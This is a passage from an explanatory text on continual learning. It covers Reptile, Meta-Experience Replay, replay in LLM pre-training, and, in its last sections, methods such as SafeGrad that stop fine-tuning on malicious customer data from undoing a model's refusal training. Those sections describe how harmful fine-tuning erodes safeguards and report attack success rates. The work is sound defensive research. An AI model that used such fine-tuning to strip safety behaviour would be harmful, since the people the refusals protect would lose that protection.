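Ordinary gradient descent with random batches makes this same movement, so it also favours agreement slightly. Reptile's interpolation strengthens this preference relative to the distance moved. With $\epsilon=0.1$, Reptile moves about as far as gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta/10$, but its weight on the inner product is $\beta/2$, ten times the $\beta/20$ that gradient descent would have.

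The argument assumes that the batches are random samples of the same data. If every batch came from the new task, Reptile would align the new task's gradients only with each other. MER therefore mixes in replayed examples. For each new example, it draws several small batches from a memory filled by reservoir sampling, adds the new example to each, and takes one gradient step per example. Single-example steps strengthen this alignment because $s$ steps contribute $s$ losses to the objective but $s(s-1)/2$ inner products.

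On small networks, Riemer and colleagues measured whether this worked. With plain replay, as described earlier, new and old gradients conflicted on average. With MER, the average inner product was slightly positive:

| Benchmark | Random replay | MER |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | −0.57 | +0.04 |
| Rotated MNIST | −1.65 | +0.02 |
| Permuted MNIST, 100 small tasks | −1.28 | +0.13 |

Smaller gradients could explain why MER's values are so close to zero, but not the change of sign. MER also outperformed GEM, especially with little storage. On Rotated MNIST, it scored 77.4% to GEM's 67.4% with 200 stored images, and 89.6% to 87.6% with 5,120. Some of that lead came from replay itself and from how MER filled its memory, because Riemer and colleagues' versions of plain replay also beat GEM until both methods used the same kind of memory. Adding Reptile to replay improved accuracy further.

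### Meta-Experience Replay in pre-training

In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) applied MER to much larger models. They trained models of 99 million, 560 million, 1 billion and 6 billion parameters on English, then French, then German text, with 100 billion tokens per language. They kept the memory on disk with no fixed limit, so the constraint was computation. Replayed text made up 25% or 50% of each batch, which multiplied the computation per new token by 1.33 or 2.

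This version of Reptile is much simpler than the original. The models trained normally with AdamW on mixed batches, and after every 500 steps the parameters moved back to a point one tenth of the way from their values before those steps to their values after them. This requires one spare copy of the parameters and almost no extra computation, and it never computes an inner product.

Abbes and colleagues tested the models on three English benchmarks, covering everyday situations (HellaSwag), physical common sense (PIQA) and medical research questions (PubMedQA). Some of the averages they print do not match the individual scores, so the table gives averages calculated from those scores:

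| Training | 99M | 560M | 1B | 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language after another | 41.9 | 58.0 | 60.7 | 69.3 |
| Reptile only | 47.5 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
| 25% replay | 50.6 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 75.6 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 54.4 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 76.8 |
| 50% replay | 55.4 | 60.7 | 64.0 | 72.9 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 58.2 | 61.2 | 63.8 | 77.1 |
| Joint training on all languages | 51.9 | 60.7 | 62.4 | 76.0 |

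For the largest model, MER leads joint training by 1.1 points, based on the three joint-training scores in the paper's table, which average 76.0. The paper's text gives that average as 72.6, which would make the lead 4.5 points. Adding Reptile to 50% replay appears to gain 4.2 points at this size, but most of that comes from one odd result on PubMedQA, where replay alone scored 64.9, against 73.2 with half as much replay. At 1 billion parameters, Reptile made practically no difference.

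Abbes and colleagues report that 50% replay with Reptile forgot least at every model size. In their loss tables for the largest model, however, most of the benefit appears before there was anything to forget:

| Training, 6B model | English loss after English | English loss at the end | French loss after French | French loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language after another | 1.90 | 2.00 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
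| Reptile only | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 25% replay | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 50% replay | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 25% replay and Reptile | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 50% replay and Reptile | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The first column describes the models before they saw any French or German, so its differences cannot come from less interference between languages. After that, the English loss rose by 0.10 with no protection and by 0.15 with both replay and Reptile. The models with replay and Reptile ended with much lower losses mainly because they had learned English better beforehand. Forgetting was more visible in the smallest model, whose English loss rose by 1.10 without protection, 0.60 with 50% replay and 0.75 with replay and Reptile together.

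Abbes and colleagues measured losses and benchmark scores but no gradient inner products, so they infer gradient agreement from the theory behind Reptile. That theory assumes that the whole path between interpolations is short. Suppose each step closes 1% of the remaining distance to a minimum. After 500 steps, gradient descent has covered 99.3% of the original distance. The two-term expansion used above gives $500\times0.01-124{,}750\times0.0001$, or about $-7.5$ times that distance, which is in the wrong direction. AdamW also complicates the inference, because its scaling turns the plain inner product into a weighted one in which parameters with small recent gradients count for more.

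The gains may therefore come from interpolating with earlier parameters, which could help by smoothing out noisy steps. The same interpolation is the core of Lookahead, a general-purpose optimiser. Measuring gradient inner products on a few hundred held-out texts, with and without Reptile, would help to decide between the explanations.

The evidence that replay itself helps is stronger. With 50% replay, the 560-million-parameter model reached about the same average loss over the three languages as the 1-billion-parameter model without replay. Abbes and colleagues conclude from the trend across all four model sizes that 25% replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that increasing replay from 25% to 50% is not.

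### Safety training as the old task

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and later fine-tuning can undo this. It is a case of forgetting in which the old task is refusing, and a handful of safety examples can serve as the memory. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its model on their own data, some of which may be malicious. At each step, SafeGrad computes the gradient $g$ of the customer's data and the gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ of a batch of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, it projects $g$ with A-GEM's formula. It then adds the safety gradient:

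$$z=g_{\text{projected}}+\rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

With $\rho=1$, the default, this combines replay with a one-sided projection. For $g=(1,0)$ and $g_{\text{safe}}=(-1,2)$, the update is $(-0.2,\,2.4)$, the same as CORD's when CORD protects the old gradient. This update slightly raises the loss on the customer's data.

The conflict grew with the share of harmful examples. The cosine between the two gradients was $0.02$ for clean data, $-0.05$ when a quarter of the data was harmful, and $-0.16$ when all of it was. These values are small, but much larger in magnitude than the cosine of about 0.0007 typical of random directions in a space of 2 million dimensions, roughly the size of a small adapter.

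In the main experiment, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters learned to classify film reviews from 1,000 examples, with 100 safety examples available. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model afterwards answered unsafely:

| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed into the data | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 3.9 |
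| 20% | 54.1 | 32.7 | 4.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 4.2 |

Accuracy on the reviews fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%, averaged over five proportions of harmful data. Yi and colleagues found similar protection for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

The last two columns differ in more than the projection. SafeGrad also gives the safety examples a fixed weight at every step, and it trains the model to match the original model's full output probabilities instead of just writing a refusal. With refusals as the target, SafeGrad's unsafe rate at a harmful share of 20% was 11.7%, so the choice of target accounts for part of the gain. The ablations do not test the safety gradient at the same weight without projection. Such a step would still lower the safety loss to first order unless the customer's gradient were much longer than the safety gradient, more than 20 times as long at a cosine of $-0.05$. The customer's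 gradient can be that much longer early in training, because a model that still matches the original has a safety gradient of zero. SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory and time as plain fine-tuning, or about twice as much with refusals as the target.

A different approach needs no safety examples at all. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, ignore the direction of the gradients and use only their size. From each batch, their method first drops examples with unusually high or low losses, which leaves about 68%. It then computes the gradient of each remaining example and trains on the fifth of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the median. To find out whether size matters, they compared subsets of 3,000 examples from a harmless set of 15,000 instructions. The table shows how often attacks on the model succeeded:

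| Examples used for fine-tuning | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Gradients of medium size | 5.8% | 4.9% |

A simple explanation follows from the inner-product formula. If the cosines are similar, the examples with the largest gradients do the most damage. Many of these examples have very short answers, such as a class label, whereas the original model tends to write at length. But gradient size doesn't explain all of the damage, because Bach and colleagues found that scaling down the large gradients was not enough to protect the model.

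They also looked for a conflict in direction by measuring the cosine between the gradients and the path from the safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. Over all parameters, the cosines were close to zero. Among the 1,000 entries that safety training had changed most in one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. The middle layers showed no difference.

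Selecting examples by gradient size cannot distinguish harmful examples from merely difficult ones. A large gradient often means that the model has much to learn from an example, so avoiding such examples can slow learning. When Bach and colleagues selected examples with the smallest gradients instead of medium ones, attacks on three models succeeded less often, but performance on the new tasks fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points. SafeGrad can learn from an example with a large gradient if that gradient does not oppose those of the safety examples, but it protects only the behaviour that the safety examples cover.
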